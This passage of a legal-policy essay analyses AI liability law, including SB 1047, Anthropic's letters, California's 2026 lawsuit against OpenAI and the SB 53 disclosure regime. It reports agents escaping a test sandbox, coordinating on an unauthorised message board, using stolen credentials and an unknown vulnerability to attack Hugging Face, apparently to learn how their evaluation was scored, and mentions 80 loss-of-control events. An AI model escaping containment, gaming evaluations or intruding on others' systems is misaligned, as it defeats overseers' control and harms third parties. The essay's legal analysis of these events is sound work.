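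Suppose the grid developer's testers get past its safeguards in an afternoon, and one of them tells the attorney general two months before the planned release. Without waiting for anyone to be hurt, the attorney general could have asked a judge to block the release until the model passed a specified test, but would have needed a strong case. The developer would have answered that the delay would cost it $1 billion. The judge would have had to decide whether the risk was unreasonable, using the same poor evidence of its probability that a jury would have after a blackout.

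The main penalty was also available before anyone was hurt if the violation was "an imminent risk or threat to public safety". In the version of the grid case where engineers lock out the intruder with minutes to spare, the attorney general could have argued that the danger was imminent while the intruder was inside, and that the engineers' success did not undo the violation. That argument seems right. It would have been much harder to call the danger imminent if the model had weak safeguards but nobody had yet tried to misuse it. The attorney general might have argued that "imminent" described only the risk, so any threat to public safety was enough. But courts usually apply an adjective in that position to both nouns, and the condition would have excluded very little if any threat had been enough.

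### Anthropic's two letters

Brookings reports that Anthropic requested the change to enforcement before harm, but Anthropic's proposal was rather different from what the legislature adopted. In a letter of 23 July to Buffy Wicks, chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee, Anthropic (2024) declined to support the bill as it stood but offered to support it if the legislature made all the changes listed in the letter.

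The letter proposed that developers publish a safety and security protocol, but that the state should neither prescribe nor enforce its contents. If a catastrophe happened and a company's substandard protocol had materially contributed to it, the company would share liability, even if someone else had partly caused the disaster. Before a catastrophe, the state could act only if a company:

- failed to write, publish or implement a protocol;
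- made materially false statements about it;
- created an imminent, catastrophic risk to public safety.

Anthropic's main reason was that nobody yet knew which precautions worked. Its leaders had spent months drafting the company's safety policy, and the company still found many ambiguities when it first launched a product under that policy. A state agency with no experience of building frontier models could easily make companies run the wrong tests. The threat of liability would leave the choice of precautions to the companies, which knew their systems best.

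In the letter, Anthropic also explained why a developer should be held responsible for what its users do. Courts would not hold a laptop manufacturer responsible for a terrorist attack planned on one of its machines, because the manufacturer cannot realistically prevent it. But a developer can, in principle, train a model to refuse to help. Anthropic concluded that developers have a duty to investigate potentially catastrophic uses and take reasonable measures against them.

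Anthropic thought its proposal should also appeal to honest sceptics, who could decline to guard against risks they did not believe in, "at their own peril". This is the weakest part of its argument, because the ventilator patient would share the peril without having any say in the decision, and a company that could not pay for a catastrophe would bear only part of its cost. Anthropic's argument about uncertainty is better, but it counts against detailed rules more than against a general duty of reasonable care, which leaves developers free to choose their methods.

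Under the final bill, the attorney general could still have sought an injunction against a developer that had published and followed a bad protocol, which was more enforcement power than Anthropic wanted. But the bill was weaker than Anthropic's proposal against developers that never wrote a protocol or lied about one. They would not have faced the main penalty unless harm or imminent danger followed, whereas Anthropic had been willing to let the state act before any harm. SB 53 later allowed fines without harm, though much smaller ones. Its penalty clause, the California Legislature's *California § 22757.15* (2025), sets a maximum of $1 million per violation.

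Anthropic had also objected to orders requiring a company to delete a model, because they would destroy an asset that had taken enormous time and money to create. It suggested deleting all but a few highly secured copies instead. The final bill mentioned neither remedy, although the clause allowing "any other relief" might have covered both.

In its August letter, Anthropic said the amended bill was about halfway between its own version and the original. It thought the benefits now "likely outweigh" the costs, but was not certain. It was concerned about the annual audits as well as injunctions. Auditors would have had to assess whether the developer had met all its duties, including reasonable care, under regulations written by a state agency. Anthropic thought this could bring back some of the pre-harm enforcement that the amendments had removed, though it did not expect that to happen.

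### The case for public enforcement

An attorney general can act for people who would never sue, such as households that each lose a refrigerator full of food. A class action can combine such claims, but only after the food has spoiled, whereas an attorney general can act while the harm is still a risk.

The attorney general would also have had better information than a private plaintiff. The office would have seen incident reports and unredacted protocols, and it could have demanded unredacted audit reports. California's Government Code also lets the heads of state departments, including the attorney general, issue subpoenas during an investigation. A private plaintiff usually has to file a lawsuit before it can force a company to hand over documents, and it needs some evidence to file one.

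Having one enforcer also makes the law more predictable for developers. If many victims can sue under the same statute, different juries may reach different verdicts on the same safety protocol. An attorney general can settle on one interpretation, publish it and bring the cases that matter most.

### The case against relying on the state

These advantages depend on the attorney general using the power. The earliest version of the bill required the attorney general to sue whenever there was reasonable cause to believe that someone was breaking the law. The April draft changed "shall commence" to "may bring", so the office could have ignored even a serious violation.

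A case against a frontier developer would be expensive, and the developer could afford to fight it for years. SB 1047's penalties would have gone to a state fund that supports the attorney general's enforcement work, so a large win could have helped pay for the next case. But the large penalties would have been available only after harm or imminent danger. An office that prevented a blackout by winning an early injunction might have recovered little more than its costs, which would have given it a financial reason to prefer cases where harm had already occurred.

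The attorney general would also have had trouble getting expert advice. The Frontier Model Division would have advised on possible violations, but the August amendments removed it from the bill, partly to meet Anthropic's objections. The attorney general's office could still have hired experts, if it could find enough who did not work for a frontier developer. Weil thought that proving a breach would be "extraordinarily difficult" where nobody had thought of a better precaution at the time. He was writing about the spring draft, and the August change to reasonable care would have made a breach even harder to prove.

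In its July letter, Anthropic warned that the new division might act on a political agenda. The same concern applies to an elected attorney general, especially in California, where the job often leads to higher office, as it did for Jerry Brown and Kamala Harris. An ambitious attorney general might sue an unpopular company on weak evidence, or avoid suing companies in an industry that employs many voters and pays a lot of tax. Courts offer some protection against weak lawsuits but can do very little when the attorney general chooses not to sue.

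Much of the attorney general's information would have come from the developers, who would have written the protocols, run the tests, hired the auditors and decided whether an incident was serious enough to report. A developer would have had to send the attorney general its redacted protocol before training. Its first compliance statement, which included the outcome of the risk assessment, would have been due up to 30 days after the model's first use or release. An attorney general who waited for that statement would have been too late to stop the release.

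The whistleblower rules were therefore important despite their small penalties. Employees could tell the attorney general about an unreasonable risk of critical harm even if the model was too small for the bill to cover and the company had broken no law. Without such a report, the attorney general might have had no reason to issue a subpoena.

### What a private right of action would add

A private right of action lets people other than the government sue over a violation of a statute. SB 1047 gave one to employees, who could seek an injunction if their employer retaliated against them for reporting a safety concern, but not to victims of an AI disaster. California courts do not infer such a right unless the legislature clearly intended it, as the state's supreme court held in *Lu v. Hawaiian Gardens Casino* (2010).

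According to the Senate committee's analysis, the earliest drafts directed the Frontier Model Division to propose model jury instructions for lawsuits brought by "individuals injured by a hazardous capability of a covered model". These lawsuits would probably have been ordinary negligence cases, since no clause gave the victims a new claim. The April draft replaced the phrase about injured individuals with a reference to violations of the bill.

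In the grid case, a right to sue under the statute would have helped the ventilator patient's family because the developer could not have argued that it owed no duty to strangers so far away. The legislature would already have settled that question. The family would still have had to prove that the violation caused the death.

In *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), the California Supreme Court rejected negligence claims by businesses that had lost trade, but suffered no injury or property damage, when a gas leak emptied a Los Angeles neighbourhood. The legislature could have allowed such claims under SB 1047. Restaurants could then have recovered income lost in a blackout, and developers would have owed far more.

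Private lawsuits would also have guarded against an attorney general who was short of money or unwilling to act. Lawyers who work for a share of the winnings can fund cases that a public office cannot afford. But they choose cases by what they expect to collect, so they would have been more useful after a large harm than before one. They might also have brought weak claims, hoping developers would settle.

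The legislature could have let private plaintiffs sue before anyone was hurt. California already allows such suits under Proposition 65, a 1986 ballot measure that requires businesses to warn people about toxic chemicals. Anyone can sue over a missing warning after giving the attorney general and local prosecutors 60 days to take over the case. The plaintiff can keep a quarter of any civil penalty. The law has produced thousands of claims, and businesses complain that many concern trivial exposures. Private enforcement of SB 1047 would have involved far fewer defendants, but outsiders would have had only the redacted protocols and audit reports as evidence. They could have spotted a missing or plainly inadequate protocol much more easily than a developer's failure to follow a good one.

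## Attorneys general suing under existing law

California had no law like SB 1047 when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. Four months later, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI under a public nuisance statute from 1872 and an unfair competition law from 1933. Neither law mentions software or reasonable care in training it, but together they may give the state much of what SB 1047 would have provided.

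### The attack on Hugging Face

To test how well some experimental models could hack, OpenAI ran them as agents inside a sandbox, a test environment that is supposed to be cut off from outside computers. The agents got out, and OpenAI said they used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability to reach Hugging Face's servers (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). METR later investigated and found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored.

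OpenAI announced the incident on 21 July. California Attorney General Bonta opened a formal investigation and served a subpoena at the end of September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026).

### People v. OpenAI

The California Attorney General's Office filed its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* in San Francisco on 16 November. In it, Bonta alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous, in a flawed environment and without proper oversight. The attack allegedly lasted about two and a half days. Bonta also claims that OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had escaped and were misusing other people's computing resources, and that it learned of the attack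 only when Hugging Face told it, days later.

Bonta also alleges that OpenAI deliberately leaves out or removes safeguards when it experiments on its models. This practice is partly justified, because nobody can measure the hacking ability of a model that refuses to hack. But without safeguards, OpenAI depends entirely on the sandbox and monitoring to contain the model, so its alleged failure to notice the escape is much more serious.

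The state also alleges that OpenAI assured the public it ran such tests under strict control and constant oversight while failing to follow its own internal policies. After the attack, OpenAI allegedly admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but would not give details of every incident. The state says OpenAI answered Bonta's subpoenas mainly with public material and a few dozen redacted messages.

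Bonta wants civil penalties, an injunction and an order to remove the nuisance. Boone reports that Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices he objects to. Bonta has not asked for damages on behalf of Hugging Face.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told Boone that the lawsuit appeared to single the company out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He said OpenAI had since published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and cooperated with Bonta's office. A company can still be liable for carelessness when its whole industry has the same problem, as in the case of the tugs without radios, though the fact that other labs share the problem might persuade a judge that better containment was hard to achieve. The improvements matter more for the injunction, since a judge has less reason to order what the company has already done.

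By early December, no court had tested the allegations. A California defendant normally has 30 days to respond after being served. *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (The News International, 2026) reports that Bonta repeated in a 22 November newsletter that the company had "disregarded red flags".

### Unlawful, unfair and fraudulent practices

California's Unfair Competition Law prohibits any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business act or practice". The attorney general can sue under it without showing that anyone lost money. The law has no computing threshold, so it can apply to a $2 million biology model as well as a frontier model.

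A practice is *unlawful* under the Unfair Competition Law if it breaks some other law. The state proves that violation and then gets the Unfair Competition Law's remedies for it. In *People v. The Gatalog Foundation, Inc., et al*, for instance, the California Attorney General's Office uses the Unfair Competition Law with Civil Code sections on firearms to sue people who allegedly distributed computer code for 3D-printing guns.

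It is less obvious which law OpenAI broke. California's computer crime statute punishes people who knowingly access a computer without permission, and no employee told the agents to attack anyone. SB 53 is not much help either, because the state says the incident fell below that law's reporting threshold. Ordinary negligence probably does not count, because federal courts applying the Unfair Competition Law have required more than a breach of a common-law duty. The state could borrow the nuisance statutes, but then this part of the case would succeed only if the nuisance claim did.

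Courts disagree about what makes a practice *unfair*. Some weigh its harm against its usefulness and the company's reasons for it. A judge using that test would compare the danger of poorly contained experiments with the value of the experiments and the burden of containing them better, which is very close to the Hand formula. Under that test, the attorney general can already enforce something like SB 1047's duty of reasonable care, including for harms well short of a catastrophe.

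Other courts think that balancing gives judges too much freedom, so they require the unfairness to conflict with a policy already expressed in a constitution, statute or regulation. A third group borrows the FTC's test, under which a practice is unfair if it causes consumers a substantial injury that they could not reasonably have avoided and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh. Hugging Face could hardly have avoided the attack, but it was harmed as a bystander, and OpenAI would argue that the test is meant to protect consumers. The California Supreme Court has not chosen between the tests for cases like this one, so the objection that SB 1047 was too vague applies even more strongly here.

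A practice is *fraudulent* if it is likely to deceive reasonable members of the public. The state does not have to prove that OpenAI meant to mislead anyone, or that anyone believed its statements. In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), the California Supreme Court treated Nike's public defence of conditions in its suppliers' factories as commercial speech, which the state can penalise if it is misleading. OpenAI would therefore struggle to argue that its safety statements were fully protected as contributions to public debate. Its better argument is that the statements were too general to deceive anyone, or were true of most of its tests.

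This is probably the easiest claim to prove, because the state only has to compare what OpenAI said with what it did. But a developer that ran equally careless tests and made no promises about them would not be liable under this claim, so a cautious lawyer might advise it to publish less.

A judge would decide the whole case without a jury. The California Supreme Court held in *Nationwide Biweekly Administration v. Superior Court* (2020) that neither side has a right to a jury when the government sues for penalties and an injunction under this law.

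### What counts as one violation

The maximum penalty is $2,500 per violation, and California is seeking that amount, according to EconoTimes' *California Seeks Injunction Over Alleged OpenAI Agent Breaches* (2026). The statute does not define a violation, and courts decide how to count violations based on the facts. For OpenAI, the counting method could change the maximum total penalty by a factor of a million.

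| What the judge counts | Number of violations | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| The attack on Hugging Face | 1 | $2,500 |
| Each loss-of-control event | 80 | $200,000 |
| Each agent that joined the attack | 700 | $1.75 million |
| Each Californian who received a misleading safety statement | 1 million (assumed) | $2.5 billion |

The last method has some support. In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties for deceptive marketing of pelvic mesh implants. The trial judge had counted the deceptive communications, mostly printed materials, and imposed a penalty of $1,250 for each.

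So the state could win much more money by proving that OpenAI misdescribed its tests than by proving that it ran them badly. Penalties for even 700 violations would cost a frontier developer less than a moderately expensive safeguard. The carelessness claims are worth bringing mainly for the injunction. In seeking one, the state would benefit from the *IT Corp.* presumption in favour of public authorities, because the Unfair Competition Law expressly provides for injunctions.

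The state can also seek profits more easily now. Courts used to limit repayment under this law to money the defendant had taken from the people being repaid, but since 2024 a statute has let the attorney general seek other profits from unfair competition. It would still be hard to determine what OpenAI earned from a test that went wrong. The state would probably have to argue that skimping on containment saved money, or that false reassurance brought in customers.

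### Public nuisance

A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right that everyone shares, such as the right to use a road or breathe clean air. California's Civil Code covers anything that is harmful to health or obstructs the free use of property, if it affects a whole community or a considerable number of people at once. The interference must be substantial, and it is unreasonable if the harm outweighs the social value of the conduct. The state must also show that the defendant created or helped create the nuisance.

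Bonta will have little trouble showing that OpenAI created whatever nuisance the agents caused. Identifying a shared right will be harder, because Hugging Face is one company, and breaking into one company is not normally a public nuisance, however many intruders there are. The state argues that OpenAI's testing endangers anyone whose computer is connected to the internet. It cites later incidents, including attacks on databases of widely used code and on foreign government databases of health information.

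Old cases about explosives suggest that fear of future attacks can count as interference, though OpenAI can argue that it does not. In *Cheatham v. Shearon* (1851), the Tennessee Supreme Court held that a powder magazine in a populous part of Nashville was a nuisance because people living nearby had to put up with the danger whether or not it exploded. A company that has lost control of its agents 80 times looks much like the owner of a badly kept magazine. The comparison is weaker if most of those events were trivial, which is presumably one reason Bonta wants the details.

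If the state proves a nuisance, the judge can order OpenAI to abate (remove) it. Abatement addresses the remaining danger and does not compensate people for past losses. The judge might require OpenAI to run hacking tests only on machines with no physical route to the internet, and to have someone who can stop the tests watch them. In some cases the defendant also has to pay into a fund for removing the danger.

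California's biggest success of this kind, a lawsuit over lead paint, took 19 years. Santa Clara County sued companies that had sold the paint in 2000, and other cities and counties joined the suit. They argued that the companies had promoted the paint for use inside homes while knowing that it poisoned children. The trial judge ordered three companies to pay $1.15 billion into a fund for removing the paint. In *People v. ConAgra Grocery Products* (2017), an appeals court agreed that the companies had created a public nuisance but limited the fund to homes built before 1951. The trial judge then reduced the sum to $409 million, and the companies settled for $305 million in 2019.

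Oklahoma tried the same approach with opioids and lost. A trial judge ordered Johnson & Johnson to pay $465 million for its part in the state's addiction crisis, but the Oklahoma Supreme Court reversed the judgment in 2021. The majority held that nuisance law does not cover making, marketing and selling a lawful product. The judges reasoned that the company had no control over its pills after selling them, and that extending nuisance law that far would leave manufacturers' liability without a clear limit. In the same year, a California trial judge rejected a nuisance claim against four opioid makers on the narrower ground that the local governments had not shown that misleading marketing led doctors to write medically inappropriate prescriptions.

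These cases differ from the Hugging Face attack in ways that favour the state. OpenAI had not sold anything. The agents ran on models it controlled, and it could have shut them down if it had known what they were doing. The Oklahoma court's main objections therefore have little force here.

They would be much stronger in the grid case, because there the developer has sold a lawful service that someone else misused. Even the lead-paint decision would not help the state much, because the companies in that case had encouraged the use that did the damage, and no developer advertises its model for attacking utilities.

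### What New Mexico won from Meta

New Mexico has won large sums from Meta under laws older than the company. In March 2026 a jury awarded the state $375 million after finding that Meta had knowingly harmed children's mental health and concealed what it knew about sexual exploitation on its platforms. The state had sued under a 1970 consumer protection law (Associated Press, *New Mexico attorney general hopes Meta ruling leads to Big Tech review*, 2026). In August the judge added $567 million. *New Mexico Fines Meta $942 Million as "Public Nuisance"* (Terrell, 2026) connects the combined total with the state's nuisance claim.

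The judge also ordered changes to Facebook and Instagram, including better age verification and fewer addictive features. Like the lead-paint fund, the money will pay for abatement. Treatment for young people will take $420 million, and the rest will go to prevention, screening and similar work over five years.

In a second case, about privacy and misleading statements to Facebook users, the jury found about 43.9 million violations. At the law's maximum of $5,000 each, Meta would have owed nearly $219.5 billion. *'No corporation is too powerful'* (Hendricks, 2026) reports that the judge cut this to $25 billion on 21 October, or about $570 per violation. Meta argued that the state had never shown that any New Mexican saw the statements, relied on them or was harmed by them.

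Meta plans to appeal both judgments, and the $25 billion one looks vulnerable. The US and New Mexico constitutions forbid excessive fines, and the judge's own reduction of almost nine-tenths shows that the number of violations is a poor guide to the right amount. California also forbids excessive fines. Its supreme court held in *People ex rel. Lockyer v. R.J. Reynolds* (2005) that a civil penalty must be proportionate, based on factors including the harm and the defendant's blame and ability to pay.

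In August Meta also agreed to pay up to $18 billion over ten years to settle child-safety claims by 48 states, according to *Meta Reaches $18B Settlement With States* by Ortutay, Chan and Huamani. California's share is at least $1.5 billion, or roughly $40 per resident, whereas New Mexico's $942 million is about $450 per resident. But unlike New Mexico's money, California's does not depend on an appeal, only on a court approving the settlement.

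I would not infer much about lawsuits over AI safety from these sums, because Meta has billions of users and the evidence covered years of its conduct toward them.

 

OpenAI also has a vast number of users, so its statements to them could be expensive. But the attack itself had few direct victims, and the Meta cases don't show that a court would impose a large penalty for a dangerous experiment that did little damage.

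### Florida's ten counts and the other states

On 1 June 2026, before the Hugging Face attack, Florida sued OpenAI over harm that ChatGPT had allegedly done to users. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) lists claims for deceptive and unfair practices, negligence, strict liability, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance among the ten counts. The state wants up to $10,000 per violation, damages, an injunction and OpenAI's profits from the alleged wrongdoing. In its complaint, the Florida Attorney General's Office also seeks to hold Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, personally liable for "reckless and willful conduct".

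The negligence count requires the state to prove that OpenAI failed to take reasonable care, so a state can litigate SB 1047's central question without SB 1047. But negligence also requires an injury, and the injured people are mostly ChatGPT users and their families, who can sue for themselves. OpenAI will probably argue that the state cannot recover their losses in negligence or make the company pay for ordinary public services. Under strict liability, the state would not have to prove a lack of reasonable care, but there is a question of whether ChatGPT is a product.

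Unlike California's Unfair Competition Law, Florida's consumer protection statute lets the state recover consumers' actual damages, which avoids part of this problem. Florida's penalties apply only to wilful violations, but the statute counts a violation as wilful if the company should have known that its conduct was unfair or deceptive, a standard close to negligence.

Eight more states, from Arizona to West Virginia, filed separate but coordinated suits on 14 October. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that these suits too mainly concern children and misleading claims about ChatGPT. Some of the states also ask the courts to restrict the development of self-improving models unless OpenAI can show that the models are aligned with human values. Such an order would be unusual under a consumer protection statute, and it would put the burden of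 proof on the developer, much as "reasonable assurance" did in the June draft of SB 1047.

Attorneys general also investigate companies together, sharing documents, experts and staff. Joint investigation may be the only practical way for a small state to investigate and sue a frontier developer. A multistate investigation of Instagram that became public in 2021 led to the 2023 federal lawsuit that Meta has now settled. But the process is slow, taking five years in that case from the announcement of the investigation to the settlement. A model released at the start of a process that long would be long obsolete by the end.

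### The nonprofits' attempt to stop frontier development

Four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies on 12 November, four days before California sued OpenAI. They want a judge to stop all five from developing or deploying new AI models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). Their lawyer is Matthew Platkin, a former attorney general of New Jersey.

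Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* relies only on that statute and seeks no money. Much of its opening consists of the companies' own warnings, such as an estimate by Anthropic's Dario Amodei of about a 25% chance that AI goes "really, really badly". It also lists incidents in which AI agents allegedly broke into an Australian government health database and sent a false report to the Philadelphia police.

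Since California voters approved Proposition 64 in 2004, private plaintiffs have had to show that they lost money or property because of the unfair competition in order to sue. An attorney general does not have to show such a loss. The nonprofits may be able to meet the test, because the state supreme court held in *California Medical Association v. Aetna Health of California* (2023) that an organisation can qualify by diverting staff time to counter a practice that threatens its mission, provided that it did not do so merely to prepare the lawsuit.

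Private nuisance claims face a similar obstacle. Midpage's *Hunt v. OpenAI, Inc* (2025) summarises a suit by an AI safety advocate who wanted to keep OpenAI's products out of Hawaii until the company adopted safety measures. A federal court found that Hunt lacked standing but allowed an amended nuisance claim.

The nonprofits' larger problem is the injunction they want. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), the practices the nonprofits call unlawful include recursive self-improvement and developing artificial general intelligence or superintelligence. No California statute prohibits either by name. The executives' warnings are good evidence that harm was foreseeable, but a judge would also have to weigh the benefits of an entire technology. California courts can refuse an injunction under this law if it would draw them into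 complex questions of policy, and this one is a strong candidate for refusal. Bonta's request for safer testing at one company is much easier to grant.

### The Hugging Face attack under SB 1047

Even if SB 1047 had been in force, it would have added nothing to Bonta's case unless OpenAI's experimental models had crossed both of its thresholds. Most of that year's Claude models stayed below at least one.

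Nobody died and the damage was far below $500 million, so no critical harm occurred. Bonta could still have sued over the risk of one, but he would have had to show that the models posed an unreasonable risk of a catastrophe, which requires much more than showing that they might break into another company. He would have pointed out that hundreds of agents had worked together for days, using a previously unknown vulnerability, and asked what would have happened if they had got into a power grid. OpenAI would have answered that the agents were looking for information about their test scores and never came close to anything like that.

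The attack happened during testing, so OpenAI would have invoked the exception for reasonable evaluation to avoid the duties that began before use or release. That defense might well have failed if Bonta could prove his allegations about the test environment and the monitoring. OpenAI would then also have had to show that, before running the models, it had assessed their dangers and taken reasonable care to install appropriate safeguards.

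The duties that began before training applied either way. The cybersecurity duty is a poor fit because it was meant to keep outsiders away from the model, and here the model got out. OpenAI could also have argued that it met the shutdown duty, since it may have been able to stop the models throughout the attack, even if it didn't know it needed to.

Under SB 1047, Bonta's best claim would have been that OpenAI failed to follow its safety and security protocol. He already alleges that it ignored its internal policies, and the relevant ones would have been in the protocol, which OpenAI would have been legally bound to implement. If the protocol had contained nothing useful about containing agents, he could have relied on the duty to take reasonable care to implement other appropriate measures. Neither claim would have depended on what OpenAI told its customers.

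SB 1047's protocols, audits and incident reports would also have given Bonta better evidence, though OpenAI might have disputed whether it had to report many of the 80 events. Even so, he could have enforced a specific legal duty, whereas he now has to fight over the scope of a subpoena.

A violation of SB 1047 would probably have counted as an *unlawful* practice under the Unfair Competition Law. District attorneys and some city attorneys could then have sued, although the bill itself gave that power only to the attorney general. Private plaintiffs who had lost money or property might have been able to sue too. In *Rose v. Bank of America* (2013), the California Supreme Court let customers base an unfair competition claim on a federal banking law after Congress had removed their right to sue under that law directly. Private plaintiffs could have sought an injunction or the return of money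 they had paid, but not damages.

If the theft of credentials or the intrusion counted as harm to property, SB 1047's main penalty would have been larger than any amount in the table except the one for the claim about misleading statements. The bill would have added much less to Bonta's power to get an injunction, which he already has under both laws he is using. Hugging Face would still have had to sue OpenAI itself to recover the cost of investigating the attack and repairing its systems.

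## Disclosure laws enacted in place of a duty of care

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Chayes, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2025), written by experts whom Newsom convened after his veto, recommended a "trust but verify" approach. Developers would choose their own precautions and disclose them, and the state would gain ways to check the disclosures. California enacted this approach in SB 53, and New York and Illinois followed with similar laws. All three laws require the largest developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, follow it and report serious incidents, but none requires developers to take reasonable care.

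The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) mentions care once, in a finding that collective safety "will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care". The findings come before the operative clauses and explain why the legislature acted, and nobody can sue over them.

The Carnegie Endowment (2025) attributed the change of approach partly to the controversy over SB 1047. In Wharton's *SB 53*, Jon Iwry describes it as a move from redress after harm to prevention before it. That contrast is misleading, because most of SB 1047's duties also applied before any harm. The change was in who sets the standard. Under SB 1047 a court could have found a developer's precautions inadequate, whereas under SB 53 a court can only compare them with the developer's own plan.

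### What the three laws require

The plan, which the laws call a frontier AI framework, must describe the developer's approach to ten topics, including how it decides that a model's capabilities are dangerous, what it does about them, how it protects the weights and how it manages risks from using models internally. When it releases a new frontier model, the developer must also publish a transparency report summarising its risk assessments. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or its compliance with the framework, though reasonable statements made in good faith are exempt.

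| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| Who has the main duties | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, if annual revenue exceeds $500 million | Same | Same |
| What they publish | A framework, and a report on each new model | Same | Same, plus audit reports |
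| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Independent audits | None | None | Every year from 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Who can sue for penalties | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |

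The three laws are so alike that Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes them as a national standard in practice. All three keep SB 1047's threshold for computing operations but drop its $100 million cost threshold.

An earlier version of California's bill was stronger. *SB 53* (2025), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection written two weeks before Newsom signed the bill, lists what the bill's supporters gave up to address opposition. They dropped independent audits that would have begun in 2030, lowered the maximum penalty from $10 million, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million.

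The definition of catastrophic risk is narrower than SB 1047's definition of critical harm in a way that matters for the grid case. It covers a foreseeable risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, from a single incident in which a model does one of these things:

- gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
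- carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime with no meaningful human oversight;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The stranger who attacked the utility planned the attack himself with the model's help. SB 1047 could have covered such an attack, but SB 53 covers a cyberattack only when the model acts more or less alone. A developer could therefore comply with SB 53 even if its framework never mentioned people using its model to attack power grids. It probably would not have to report the blackout either.

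### The deployment ban that New York dropped

The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 was much closer to SB 1047. According to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, the bill prohibited large developers from deploying a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. Penalties went up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

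Like the similar ban in SB 1047, the clause amounted to a duty of care at deployment, and the attorney general could have enforced it before anyone was hurt.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025, but only after the legislature's leaders had agreed to change it. New York governors often secure such changes through a chapter amendment, a second bill that rewrites the one just signed. *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025) describes Hochul as an active user of the process, which lets her reshape a bill she might otherwise veto. Lawmakers introduced the amending bill in January. *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (MultiState, 2026) reports that it replaced much of the original text with California's.

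The deployment ban was among the provisions removed. Wikipedia's article *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* attributes its removal to the negotiations with Hochul, who signed the amendment on 27 March 2026. The final Act instead requires the developer to describe, in its framework, how it reviews its risk assessments when deciding whether to deploy. If testers get past a model's safeguards in an afternoon and the developer honestly publishes that result, it can release the model without violating the Act, unless its own framework rules that out.

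New York kept the 72-hour deadline and, as *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains, created an office in its Department of Financial Services that can make rules. Those rules could require much more detail than California gets, but they could hardly restore a ban that the legislature had just removed.

### A weak plan kept and a strong plan broken

Suppose again that a developer tests for two afternoons when a competent test takes six weeks, but that it is now testing whether its agents can attack a utility unaided. If it publishes a framework promising two afternoons of testing, keeps the promise and truthfully reports the results, it has complied with SB 53. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the law "does not prescribe any particular standards" for the disclosures. Under SB 1047, the attorney general could have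 called the specialist who thinks six weeks necessary to testify and asked the court to find the testing unreasonable.

Illinois's auditors would probably not object either. Their job is to check compliance, and two afternoons comply.

Publishing the plan still has some value, because the specialist can criticise it and a large customer can demand better or buy from someone else. But the ventilator patient is not a customer and cannot make the developer test for longer.

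If a rival promises six weeks of testing but stops after five to release its model sooner, it has broken the law, even though it tested far more than the other company. The attorney general could seek a penalty of up to $1 million even if the model never hurts anyone. But if each week of delay costs $20 million in sales, the fine is much smaller than what the rival gains by skipping a week. The rival could also have avoided the fine by promising only four weeks.

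The developer could also have changed its framework, which SB 53 allows as long as it publishes the new version, with a justification, within 30 days. A developer might shorten a six-week period to five weeks one morning, release the model that afternoon, and publish the change and its justification 30 days later. The attorney general would argue that the published framework binds the company until it publishes another, and that leaving the old one on its website was misleading. I think that is the better reading, but the text of the law does not settle it.

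Developers have been promising less. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* cites an index from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, which found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development near certain red lines. Competition was probably a bigger reason than fear of a $1 million fine, but SB 53 did not prevent these retreats.

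### Why OpenAI did not have to report the Hugging Face attack

SB 53 counts four kinds of event as critical safety incidents:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

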